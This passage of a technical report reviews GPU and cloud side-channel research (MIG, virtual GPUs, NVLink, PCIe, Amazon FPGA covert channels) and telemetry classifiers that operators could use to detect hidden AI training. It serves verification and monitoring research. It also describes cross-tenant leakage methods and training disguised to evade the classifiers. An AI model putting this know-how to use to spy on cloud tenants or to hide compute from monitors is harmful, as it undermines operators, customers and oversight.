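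Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to identify the same 20 language models, again during inference, with an F1 of up to 93.7%. Other classifiers recognised 25 GPU sample programs with an F1 of 93.6% and 25 CPU benchmarks with an F1 of 89.0%. The CPU benchmarks did not use the GPU, so this channel can expose a tenant who is running nothing on the GPU.

The researchers also trained a classifier on traces from a research cloud and tested it on a commercial provider's GH200, which had different driver and software versions. It identified the right language model 72% of the time. Most of Side and colleagues' website classifiers did far worse on a different setup, falling below 5% accuracy, but both machines in the newer test had the same type of GPU.

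This classifier relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier attack across MIG partitions that also worked only during loading. An observer who arrived mid-run would miss this burst, just as they would miss the start-up phase in Tan and colleagues' traces, unless an interruption forced the run to reload its model.

NVIDIA does not consider the *PAGE404* leak a security issue, partly because the information is coarse-grained. Coarse information might be enough for a verifier who only wants to know whether a neighbour is training a model. But neither MIG study tested a training run, so there is no evidence that these leaks would reveal one.

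### Virtual GPUs and GPUs used in turns

Under NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which Side and colleagues also used, virtual machines take turns on the compute cores, milliseconds at a time. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) found in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* that one machine's turn leaves traces for the next. All the virtual machines share a cache of recent memory-address translations, so when the observer's turn comes round again, it can check which of its translations the neighbour has displaced.

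With this method, a classifier identified with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites another virtual machine was opening. It recognised 44 of the sites every time and two only 45% of the time. In the video game *Counter-Strike 2*, the observer could detect an opponent hiding behind a wall. Jin and colleagues did not test any AI workload. They chose virtual GPUs because cloud providers use them for desktops and games, whereas tenants use MIG partitions mainly for training neural networks and scientific computing. NVIDIA decided the leak was not a bug, but said newer GPUs would isolate address translations better.

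If a GPU has neither partitions nor virtual machines, programs take turns on the whole chip by default. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) showed in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that the length of these turns reveals information about the program running. A turn has a maximum length but can be shorter, depending on how much work the program has ready. The observer runs a program that does very little work but needs more than one turn to finish, so its running time includes the neighbour's turn in between. Unlike the other methods, this does not require the two programs to compete for memory or a link.

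The neighbour's program trained one of 20 image-recognition models on pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. Many of the models were close relatives, such as versions of ResNet with 18 to 152 layers, so telling them apart was harder than telling apart the ten very different models that Tan and colleagues used. The average F1 over three consumer GPUs was 94.40%. It was 94.8% when the neighbour trained on the same pictures as in the reference traces and 94.0% when it trained on new ones. The result on new pictures is useful because an outsider would not have a developer's training data.

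Other programs on the GPU made much more difference. The researchers ran one, two or three copies of a linear-algebra program in the background, and average F1 fell to 73.74%. The average was 85.87% when the reference and test traces had the same number of copies, and 67.67% when the numbers differed. The worst result, with one copy during profiling and three during the test, was 50.16%, which is still ten times better than guessing. The drop when the numbers differed suggests that the classifier had partly learned the background activity along with the model.

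Kim and colleagues point out that training repeats the same work many times, which gives an observer many attempts. More attempts would average out random errors, but they would not help if two models produced nearly the same pattern or if the background activity differed throughout from that in the reference traces. Every candidate was an image model in training, so the experiment did not measure how often other workloads would be mistaken for training.

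Some methods for shared GPUs try to identify a model's structure as well as its name. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), *Leaky DNN* (2020) used delays from switching between programs to infer the types and order of layers in a network. Tan and colleagues could not separate one layer from another from behind a PCIe switch. Details about layers would interest a competitor more than a verifier.

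*TEXAS*, Motta's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, covers the widest range of AI workloads among these experiments. Motta timed two kinds of memory operation on consumer GPUs while another program ran one of 30 workloads, including image models, language models, image generators and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier identified the broad category of workload from these timings with an F1 above 0.90. When it identified individual models, F1 ranged from 0.63 for similar designs to 0.96 for distinctive ones. The classifier needed reference traces from the same type of GPU.

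Motta's study comes closer than most of the others to workload classification because it includes mining, a common GPU job unrelated to AI. But its categories are types of model, and the neural networks ran in both training and inference, so a classifier could get the category right without being able to tell training from inference.

### The tested workloads and frontier training

| Study | What the users shared | Workloads | Any training? | Largest model | Result |
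|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | A GPU's cache, over NVLink | Six sample programs, one small network | Yes, without a classifier | About 0.4 million parameters | 99.91% accuracy on the sample programs |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond the Bridge* | NVLink | Four molecular simulations | No | None | No classifier |
| Zhang and colleagues, *NVBleed*, local tests | NVLink | Eight molecular simulations, ten networks | Yes, all ten networks | VGG16, about 140 million | F1 82–88% from timing, 91–95% with counters |
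| Gu and colleagues | A GPU split by MIG | 20 language models, graph analysis and others | No | 3 billion | F1 94.28% on the language models |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | A GPU split by MIG, and its driver | 20 language models, 25 GPU programs, 25 processor benchmarks | No | 3 billion | F1 93.7% on the language models |
| Jin and colleagues | A virtualised GPU | 100 websites, one video game | No | None | 91% accuracy on the websites |
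| Kim and colleagues | A whole GPU, in turns | 20 image models, 200 websites | Yes, all 20 models | VGG-19, about 140 million | F1 94.40% on the models, 73.74% with noise |
| Motta | A whole GPU | 30 workloads, including cryptocurrency mining | Yes | At least 7 billion | F1 above 0.90 by category, 0.63–0.96 by model |

*NVBleed* cites Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, as an example of a large training run. That model had 65 billion parameters and trained on 2,048 GPUs for 21 days. Llama 3.1 is nearly 3,000 times the size of VGG16. Motta's language models are closer in size to Llama 3.1, but Motta must have compressed them or kept part of them in main memory, because a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter and the RTX 4070 that ran them has 12 GB.

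The gap in computation is much wider. The training runs in *NVBleed* lasted 100 steps, with 64 images per step. VGG16 needs about 31 billion operations for a forward pass on one image, and roughly three times as many for the forward and backward passes together. Each run therefore took about 6 × 10^14 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about 17 billion times higher.

This gap matters less than the difference in what each server does, because an observer sees only one server at a time, and a few seconds of a long run could look much like a short run. Every GPU can hold a complete copy of VGG16, but a frontier model has to be split across GPUs, which then also have to pass intermediate results to each other within each step. That would change the timing of the traffic, and none of these studies tested whether a classifier trained on small models would recognise the new pattern.

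## Trials on commercial clouds and production software

On a commercial cloud, the provider decides where each customer's work runs and may not publish how its servers are wired, so researchers cannot simply place the observer next to its target as they did in the laboratory. Several groups have tried their methods on servers rented from Amazon, Alibaba and Google, and one also tested unmodified software for serving language models.

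### Mapping Amazon's FPGA servers

Amazon began renting out FPGAs in late 2016 through a service called F1. Customers could rent one, two or eight FPGAs. No two customers shared an FPGA, but each server held eight, so up to eight customers could share a server.

Tian, Giechaskiel and colleagues (2021), in *Cloud FPGA Cartography using PCIe Contention*, worked out which FPGAs shared hardware by having one move a lot of data while another measured its own transfer speed. That speed was over 3 GB/s on a quiet server and fell below 1 GB/s when the two FPGAs were attached to the same processor. The researchers rented five complete servers, tested every combination of the 40 FPGAs, and found interference only within groups of four, which fits a server with two processors and four FPGAs attached to each.

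The researchers then rented 20 single FPGAs in Amazon's Virginia region, and 19 of them shared a processor with at least one of the others. In further tests across four regions, 54 of 60 FPGAs shared a processor with another. In three of the regions, the next FPGA rented had a 38–58% chance of sharing a processor with the previous one. After ten more rentals, the chance that at least one shared it was about 80%.

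These percentages show how often Amazon placed the researchers' own rentals together. Tian and colleagues did not measure the chance of being placed with a particular stranger, which would depend on how many servers Amazon had and when the stranger rented. Their method also needs a cooperating program on both FPGAs, so it can map a server but can't reveal who else is on it. A customer who rented all eight FPGAs on a server had no neighbours.

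In *Cross-VM Information Leaks in FPGA-Accelerated Cloud Environments*, Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer (2021) used temperature to link FPGAs attached to different processors in the same server, which PCIe contention could not do. Without refreshing, memory chips lose data faster when they are warm, and the boards in one server warm up and cool down together. With 24 hours of readings, the researchers matched 23 of 24 FPGAs to the right server.

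### What one Amazon customer could learn about another

The same study describes a covert channel between two virtual machines on an F1 server. The sender flooded its link to signal a 1 and left it idle to signal a 0, while the receiver measured its own transfer speed. The best pair of FPGAs reached 2 kilobits per second with 97% accuracy, and all pairs attached to one processor communicated without errors at 200 bits per second.

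Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer (2022), in *Cross-VM Covert- and Side-Channel Attacks in Cloud FPGAs*, raised the covert channel's rate to 20 kilobits per second with 99% accuracy when both virtual machines ran Amazon's version of Linux. The rate could be as low as 0.3 kilobits per second when they ran different operating systems. Most of the measurements used machines rented by one user, but the channel also worked between two users. Because Amazon's own isolation separated the machines, this is good evidence that F1 customers could measurably affect each other.

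To test the side channel, the researchers bought a video-processing program from Amazon's marketplace and ran it themselves as the neighbour. The program performs a kind of inference, using trained neural networks to raise a video's resolution. They converted six versions of the same video, at three resolutions and two frame rates, while an observer on another virtual machine measured its own transfer speed. Whenever a conversion was running, that speed dropped by a few megabytes per second from roughly 320. Conversions took longer at higher resolutions and frame rates. A 720p video took about twice as long at 30 frames per second as at 15.

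The observer could therefore tell when the neighbour was converting a video and for how long. Giechaskiel and colleagues say that an observer can also deduce some properties of the video, but running time alone does not determine them, because a longer video with a lower frame rate could take just as long. The researchers did not build a classifier or report how often such guesses would be right. They also observed only one program, so the test does not show whether the observer could tell video conversion from other work.

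The signal became clearer when a third virtual machine filled the link with traffic. The observer could then see the boundaries between five conversions in a row, but the conversions took 33% longer. A verifier using this method would slow down the work it was inspecting, and the developer might notice.

The arrival of a new neighbour was much easier to detect. The researchers started five virtual machines in sequence, and Amazon placed three on the observer's part of a server. While starting up, before its user could log in, each of the three cut the observer's speed from about 1,600 to 600 MB/s. Shutting the machines down had no visible effect.

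Only one set of measurements captured the activity of other customers. Giechaskiel and colleagues ran their program on two rented machines from 5pm on 25 April 2021 to 2am the next morning. One link was mostly quiet during the evening. The other showed two brief, deep drops in speed and, later, a sustained period of contention. The researchers think the deep drops were caused by new virtual machines starting up. Other customers' ordinary activity tended to lower the speed by less than 50 MB/s. The researchers did not identify any of these customers or what they were running, and they couldn't check their explanation of the drops without access to the customers' machines.

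The F1 servers' network cards, the type of hardware that carries training traffic between servers, were also on the shared links. Saturating an FPGA's link roughly halved the neighbours' network speed, but heavy network traffic had no measurable effect on the neighbours' FPGA links. The researchers think the network traffic was too slow to fill the link, since downloads ran at only about 230 MB/s. Training clusters have much faster network cards, so their traffic might be easier to detect.

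### Web pages on Alibaba Cloud

Tan and colleagues ran their one cloud trial on Alibaba's servers. Repeating their laboratory experiment with the ten training runs in the cloud would have required two rented virtual machines with an RDMA connection, and they could not find a public cloud that offered this. They repeated only a test that recognises web pages from the traffic of an ordinary network card, so the trial involved no GPU or training run.

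The observer in this test times its own reads from a solid-state drive, which slow down when the network card is busy. On Alibaba's servers, a single card handles both storage and networking, so the two kinds of traffic compete. The classifier picked the right page out of 100 on 91.02% of test visits, compared with 93.29% in the laboratory, even though Alibaba's virtual drive allowed far fewer measurements per second (about 13,000 rather than 840,000). A cloud's slower virtual devices may therefore give little protection against this kind of recognition.

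However, the researchers controlled both the observer's program and the web browser, which ran on the same rented instance. The trial shows that traffic on Alibaba's hardware can reveal which page a browser is loading, but not whether a separate customer could measure that traffic. Alibaba may isolate customers from each other in ways that do not apply to two programs on one instance.

### Training runs and 3D characters on Google Cloud

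Zhang and colleagues did observe training on a commercial cloud, though only with small models. They repeated their NVLink test of eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training on a Google server with V100 GPUs. These were the best F1 scores:

| GPUs used by the job | Timing only | Timing and performance counters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 73.4% | 85.4% |

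The scores fall as the job spreads over more GPUs, which is a bad sign for recognising large training runs. But the scores did not fall steadily on the laboratory server, which connects its GPUs in a different pattern, so the trend may be specific to this machine. As in the laboratory, the observer and the job shared a virtual machine, though two customers would normally have separate ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers did use separate virtual machines, but with a different workload. They rented a Google server with four GPUs and divided it into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. One ran Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw 50 characters against the same background. The observer in the other machine read the performance counters on its own GPU. The readings rose and fell with the traffic between the first machine's two GPUs, even though that traffic did not cross the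 link between the two machines.

A classifier identified the character with an F1 of 88.57%, compared with about 2% for guessing. This was the best result from three classifiers at several settings. If Zhang and colleagues chose the classifier and settings by their score on the test traces, as seems likely, the method would probably do slightly worse on new traces.

The signal came from the counters, not from timing. Cloud customers can choose their own driver version, so installing NVIDIA's update, which withholds the counters, does not protect a customer from an observer who hasn't installed it.

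It is less clear whether two Google customers could end up in this position. The researchers created both virtual machines inside one rental, so the experiment did not test the measures Google uses to separate its customers. Based on earlier research on a different Google service, they also assumed that an observer could get onto the same server as its target.

### Serving software with bursty traffic

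Song and colleagues tested language models kept partly in main memory and also a more typical production setup. This setup combined vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, with LMCache, which stores intermediate results in main memory so that the GPU does not have to recompute them. They ran both programs unmodified, with a 7-billion-parameter model, on a rented server with four recent NVIDIA GPUs.

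The researchers tried four ways to produce a detectable signal. In one run, the software mostly reused stored results, and in another it constantly wrote new ones. They then sent it 48 requests at a time, which raised the peak write speed to 8.47 GB/s. Finally, they shrank the storage area so that the software had to keep replacing its contents. In all four cases, the AUC for telling activity from idleness was between 0.495 and 0.497, no better than chance.

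The server does not explain the failure. In another test on this rented machine, the observer detected artificial, continuous writes from another GPU with an AUC of 0.955, even when the observer ran under a separate user account with no special privileges.

A more likely explanation is the pattern of the traffic. LMCache wrote to main memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds between computing steps and wrote nothing most of the time. When the researchers imitated this with artificial traffic, bursts that peaked at 50 GB/s and were active 16% of the time gave an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for a continuous stream at the same speed.

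The bursts also lowered the average write rate to about 8 GB/s, so this comparison can't show whether the gaps or the lower average hid the signal. When both averaged 8 GB/s, steady traffic gave 0.57 and bursty traffic gave 0.54, a difference too small to settle the question. In a wider set of measurements, the observer detected nothing when writes averaged less than about 2 GB/s, a figure Song and colleagues call indicative because it comes from a single run.

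They also ran up to four copies of a system that stores data this way. The bursts overlapped and filled most of the gaps, but the total was only 0.85 GB/s, and the observer still detected nothing.

Other serving software did leak. The researchers configured SGLang to keep part of a 14-billion-parameter model in main memory, and it wrote about 6 GB/s almost continuously. On a different server, the observer's estimates of answer length correlated at 0.996 with the true lengths, as long as there were pauses between requests. How a company configures its servers may therefore affect leakage more than which serving program it uses.

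The same is probably true of training. A run that writes to main memory only when it saves a copy of the model would stay below 2 GB/s most of the time, while one that keeps optimizer data there might be well above it. None of these tests included a training run to confirm this.

### Whose workloads, and which servers

| Study | Rented from | Observed workload | What separated it from the observer | Result |
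|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Amazon | Test traffic | Amazon's virtual machines | Map of FPGAs sharing a processor |
| Giechaskiel and colleagues | Amazon | Video conversion | Amazon's virtual machines | Start, end and duration visible |
| Tan and colleagues | Alibaba | 100 web pages | Nothing beyond being separate programs | 91.02% accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Google | Eight simulations, ten training runs | Separate programs in one virtual machine | F1 73–97% from timing |
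| Zhang and colleagues | Google | 50 Blender characters | Virtual machines the researchers created | F1 88.57% |
| Song and colleagues | Unnamed provider | vLLM with LMCache | Separate programs on separate GPUs | No usable signal |

The researchers ran every workload in the table themselves, partly because spying on other customers would be unethical and partly because they can only calculate accuracy if they know what the neighbour was running. As a result, no trial has tested what a verifier would have to do, which is to find an unknown customer's job and label it correctly.

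The Amazon and Alibaba trials are also several years old, and cloud providers regularly replace their hardware. The F1 servers used third-generation PCIe, and the V100 GPUs at Google used the second generation of NVLink. These studies show what the companies offered at the time, but not whether Amazon still rents out F1 servers or Intel still runs DevCloud, the research cloud that Fang and colleagues used for their FPGA experiment. A verifier would need to confirm that a service still exists and repeat the measurements on its current hardware before relying on any of these results.

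Fang and colleagues had to imitate customers sharing a single FPGA. According to Giechaskiel and colleagues, such sharing was not yet a commercial service in 2022.

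## Whether frontier training runs have neighbours

A neighbour can time a training run only if the provider rents parts of the same server to both the neighbour and the developer. In the laboratory experiments and cloud trials, the researchers arranged this themselves. It could in principle happen to a frontier run too, because some leading developers rent their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. But they rent far more than a customer who wants one GPU for an afternoon, and sometimes one developer rents a whole site.

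### Who uses the largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. It measures size in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that would provide the same computing power. The table lists the five largest sites in Epoch AI's late-2026 figures and Colossus 1, an older site. The users' names come from a separate Epoch AI list.

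| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 280,000 |

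If the list of users is complete, Abilene, New Carlisle and Prometheus each serve a single developer, and an outsider could not rent even one chip there. The evidence is strongest for New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Anthropic as the only user, and *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*, from the trade publication Converge Digest, describes the site's nearly 500,000 chips as "all dedicated" to Claude, Anthropic's model. Amazon confirms that Anthropic uses Project Rainier, the cluster that includes New Carlisle, for both training and inference. Even if an outsider could rent chips at New Carlisle, the results of the GPU experiments might not apply, because those experiments all used NVIDIA hardware and the site uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips.

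Colossus 1 also has one user, Anthropic, which agreed to take all of its capacity, more than 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic said this would directly improve service for Claude subscribers, which suggests the site is mostly for inference rather than training.

Rival developers share Colossus 2. In a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX reported that it was training its Grok 5 model there while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The quoted passage does not include how SpaceX divides the hardware, and a customer paying that much could easily have whole buildings to itself.

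In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager contrasts ordinary data centres, which run millions of applications for many customers, with the company's Fairwater sites, which run "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". But the same article says that the network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team and the Copilot assistant, which is clearly more than one job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each site as a single cluster and says that the company allocates different workloads dynamically across the sites. A server might therefore work for OpenAI one week and for Copilot the next. Neither user could then time the other's transfers, because that requires both to be on the server at once.

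Some of these attributions are uncertain, since Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* calls OpenAI and Microsoft only "likely" users. Google's sites are even harder to assess. Google DeepMind trains on Google's hardware, but Google also rents hardware to outside customers, and Epoch AI is unsure how much goes to each.

### Whole servers and single GPUs

Two companies at the same site may not share a server. Whether they do depends on the smallest unit the provider rents out, which Microsoft publishes for its Azure cloud. Microsoft says that OpenAI and Microsoft's own teams train and deploy frontier models on large Azure clusters of GB200 chips. It offers these chips as virtual machines, which can take up part of a server or all of it.

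According to Microsoft's *ND H100 v5-series*, the smallest rental in Azure's main H100 range for large-scale training is one virtual machine with eight GPUs. For the newer GB200, Microsoft offers only one size, with four GPUs and two processors. Eighteen of these virtual machines make up a rack of 72 GPUs. Both sizes have an "i" in their names, which stands for "isolated size" in Microsoft's key to Azure names. Microsoft guarantees in *Virtual machine isolation in Azure* that a virtual machine of an isolated size is the only one on its server.

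Azure also rents out H100s in virtual machines with one or two GPUs, for jobs such as smaller-scale training, batch inference and video processing. Only the two-GPU size has the "i" in its name.

| Azure range | GPUs per virtual machine | "i" in the name | Strangers on the same server? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ND H100 v5 | 8 | Yes | No |
| ND GB200 v6 | 4 | Yes | No |
| NCads H100 v5, larger size | 2 | Yes | No |
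| NCads H100 v5, smaller size | 1 | No | Probably one other customer |

The last column is inferred from the names and sizes. None of the sizes that Microsoft's isolation page currently lists as guaranteed has a GPU, so the formal guarantee may not cover these machines, despite the "i" in their names. The hardware still supports the inference. A virtual machine with eight GPUs uses all the GPUs in a standard H100 server, and each of the 18 servers in a GB200 rack has four GPUs and two processors, the same as one virtual machine. The one-GPU size has half the processor cores and memory of the two-GPU size, which suggests that two customers renting the one-GPU size can share a server.

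NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack, so a customer who rented only part of a rack might share NVLink switches with another customer. A frontier run would fill whole racks, so it wouldn't share those switches.

Some providers instead rent out servers as bare metal, meaning that the customer's software runs without a virtual machine and the customer always has the whole server. Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave set their own rules, so the Azure sizes are only a guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic gets elsewhere.

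Developers also have a practical reason to avoid neighbours. Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, explains in Microsoft's account of Fairwater that one slow part of a training run holds up the entire job and leaves the other GPUs idle. Another customer competing for resources on one server could therefore delay thousands of GPUs that the developer is paying for.

### How little one server reveals about a run

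The GPT-4 figures already suggested that a neighbour who recognised training on one server could not tell how big the run was. The same is true of servers with H100s. An H100 in a well-run training job performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum. Over 90 days, a server with eight H100s would perform

8 × 4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 operations,

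where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is 0.25% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. It would take about 400 such servers, or 3,200 GPUs, to reach the threshold in 90 days. This is close to how Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale compute use: thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

A 90-day run on 200 servers would use 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, while a run of the same length on 2,000 servers would use 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold. Each server could be doing the same work at the same speed in both runs. Coordinating more servers might lengthen each training step slightly, but so might a slower network, and a neighbour could not tell which was responsible.

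The larger run is about the size of a real one. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. That is 2,000 eight-GPU servers, so one server was 0.05% of the cluster. At the speed assumed above, the cluster would need about 69 days for the model's 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a neighbour slowed one server by 1% throughout, and every other server had to wait for it, the run would take about 16 hours longer, which a developer might well notice.

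A single server is even less informative at newer sites. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one model at the same speed per H100 equivalent, it would pass 10^25 operations in under five hours. A server with eight H100s would do about 1/184,000 of that work.

### Networks, storage and power

A customer with whole servers to itself can still share other equipment with customers at the same site. Azure's "dedicated hosts" each take virtual machines from only one customer, but Microsoft states that they share the network and underlying storage infrastructure with other hosts. Training uses both, so another customer's transfers might slow down when the training servers exchange results or save a copy of the model.

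How much they would slow down depends on the equipment. On Azure's eight-GPU H100 machines, each GPU has its own 400 Gb/s network connection, so contention could arise only in the switches beyond it. Microsoft describes the network in its newest clusters as "non-blocking", meaning it has enough capacity for all the GPUs to communicate at full speed at once. In principle, this leaves little contention to measure, though uneven routing can still overload individual links. At Fairwater, Microsoft also uses separate fibre for AI traffic between sites.

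On the shared network, a verifier would also have to work out whose traffic caused a delay before asking whether that traffic came from training. A delay in a switch could come from any customer whose traffic passes through it, while a delay on a two-tenant server has only one likely source.

The task would be hard even with direct access to the network. Baker and colleagues propose that approved devices could intercept the data passing between chips, but they list as an unsolved research problem how to analyse this data to check that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared. That check is stricter than recognising training, though the device would have far more data to work with than the timings a neighbour could measure.

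Electrical power is shared more widely than any of the computing equipment. Mughees and colleagues explain that when a training run pauses to synchronise its chips or save the model, a facility's power can fall within seconds from near its maximum towards the idle level of 20–25%. Because thousands of chips pause together, the drop grows with the size of the run, which a neighbour on one server cannot observe. Batteries and other equipment may smooth out these swings before they reach the grid.

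People outside a site can detect some of its electrical behaviour. In 2025, the utility Dominion Energy traced an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second in northern Virginia to one data-centre campus among several on the affected substations. It did not identify a training run, and it had its own grid measurements, which an ordinary cloud customer lacks. Such power swings disturb the grid, so operators have reason to smooth them out, which also makes them harder to detect. To do this, Microsoft has developed software that adds work during quiet periods, along with power limits on the GPUs and on-site energy storage.

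### Where strangers are more likely to share a server

Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories. Many experiments need only a few GPUs. But a company that already rents tens of thousands of servers has little reason to rent a single GPU elsewhere, so the neighbour of a small OpenAI experiment is probably another OpenAI experiment. Start-ups and universities have no such fleet, so it is more plausible that they share servers with other customers. This too is an inference from what the providers sell, not from records of who rents it.

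Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, suits single-GPU rentals better than training from scratch does. Updating every parameter with a common optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 94 GB GPU in Azure's smaller range could handle a model of at most about 6 billion parameters. Methods that train only a small number of added parameters can work with larger models. A neighbour might be able to observe such a job, but one H100 running for 90 days performs only about 0.03% of the operations in the EU threshold.

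Inference is easy to divide because one user's request does not depend on another's, and a small model can run on part of a GPU. Microsoft has rented out pieces as small as one-sixth of an A10, an older and less powerful GPU. Frontier models are too big to share a GPU this way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB, while a server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB. Such a model needs more than one server even for inference, so the inference that other customers can observe is mostly from smaller models.

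The remaining case is a large run that a developer deliberately splits up. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect large runs to take place in a few large data centres if no rule restricts them. If an agreement banned such runs, they expect violators to spread the work over many smaller sites. A split run may still have no neighbours. Microsoft built Fairwater to train one model across distant sites, and a developer could rent 40 whole servers from each of ten providers.

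A training run would have neighbours only if the developer rented less than a whole server at a time. Reaching 10^25 operations in 90 days would take about 3,200 H100s rented singly, and even that is optimistic because the GPUs would communicate slowly. Azure's one-GPU machine has a 40 Gb/s network connection, a tenth of what each GPU gets in the eight-GPU machines, and training across different providers would probably be slower still. A developer trying to hide a run could avoid both slow connections and neighbours by renting eight-GPU machines, the normal choice for large-scale training.

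## Recognising training from measurements the operator can take

The operator of a data centre can monitor a frontier training run even if no other customer shares the servers. Modern GPUs report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic, so the operator does not need to infer traffic from delays. The operator can collect these readings, called telemetry, from every server at once and usually knows which servers belong to the same customer, so it can also estimate the size of a run.

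If training looked much like other work even in telemetry read directly from the chip, a neighbour timing its own transfers would be unlikely to recognise it.

### Ten families of model on an MIT cluster

Policy papers have cited 95% accuracy as evidence that operators can classify workloads. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommends that cloud providers classify their customers' workloads, and reports that classifiers have reached 95% accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". It attributes the result to Weiss and colleagues (2022), who used data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system.

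*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster whose GPU section had 224 servers with two V100 GPUs each. The dataset contains seven readings from each GPU, taken about nine times a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, free and used memory, two temperatures, and power draw. Given one minute of readings, a classifier had to identify which of 26 neural networks, from ten families, the GPU was running. A random forest was right up to 93.0% of the time.

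But every labelled job was an AI training job, so the test has the same gap as the laboratory test of ten small models behind a PCIe switch. Ansari describes the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training, but this dataset cannot be used to measure that, because a program that always answered "training" would score 100% on it.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 series of readings. If readings from the same job were divided between the training and test data, the classifier could identify that job partly by its similarity to readings it had already seen.

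The MIT data are more useful for deciding when to measure. The random forest scored 93.0% on a minute from the middle of each job but only 81.8% on the first minute. Tang and colleagues think this is because jobs start by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every model. Higher accuracy mid-job suits monitoring a run that lasts for months, since start-up takes up very little of it. Some of the attacks on shared GPUs, by contrast, worked only while a model was loading.

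### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the question a verifier would ask, which is whether a GPU is training a model or doing something else. They took nine readings once a second:

- how busy the GPU's processor and its memory were, as percentages
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
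- the clock speeds of the compute cores and the memory
- the data sent and received over PCIe

NVIDIA's standard management library, NVML, provides all nine measurements, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job. None of them contains the model's weights, its training data or the user's code.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB. They report 162 distinct workloads, but their breakdown by category adds up to 149.

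| Type of run | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image networks, GPT-2, language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training that the researchers altered to avoid detection |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and divided the runs into five groups. They trained a classifier on four groups, used it to label the windows in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The accuracy was 98.2%, with a precision of 97.39%, a recall of 98.90% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%.

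These figures are much closer to what a verifier needs than any from the host-link experiments, none of which tested training and other work together. But training made up 62% of the runs, so precision would be lower where training is rarer.

The false-positive rate is per 30-second window, not per job. An hour of inference contains 120 windows, so at a rate of 3.06%, three or four of them would be mislabelled as training if the errors were spread evenly. A monitor could then ignore isolated alarms. But if a few types of job cause most of the errors, those jobs would set off alarms repeatedly, and watching them for longer would not help. The overall rate does not show how the errors are distributed.

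The classifier also gives a probability of training for each window, so its user can set the probability that triggers an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that does not want to bother its customers.

In the five-group test, a classifier could learn from one run of a workload and be tested on another run of the same workload. The researchers therefore ran a harder test, in which they left one ordinary workload out of the training data completely and then tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 97.6%. The classifier recognised training in models it had never seen, which is open-world evidence that the fingerprinting of neighbours lacks. How far this extends to a frontier model depends on how much that model differs from the ones left out, since the dataset contained many models similar to those.

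When developers disguised what they were doing in ways the classifier had not seen, its detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

### What separates training from other work

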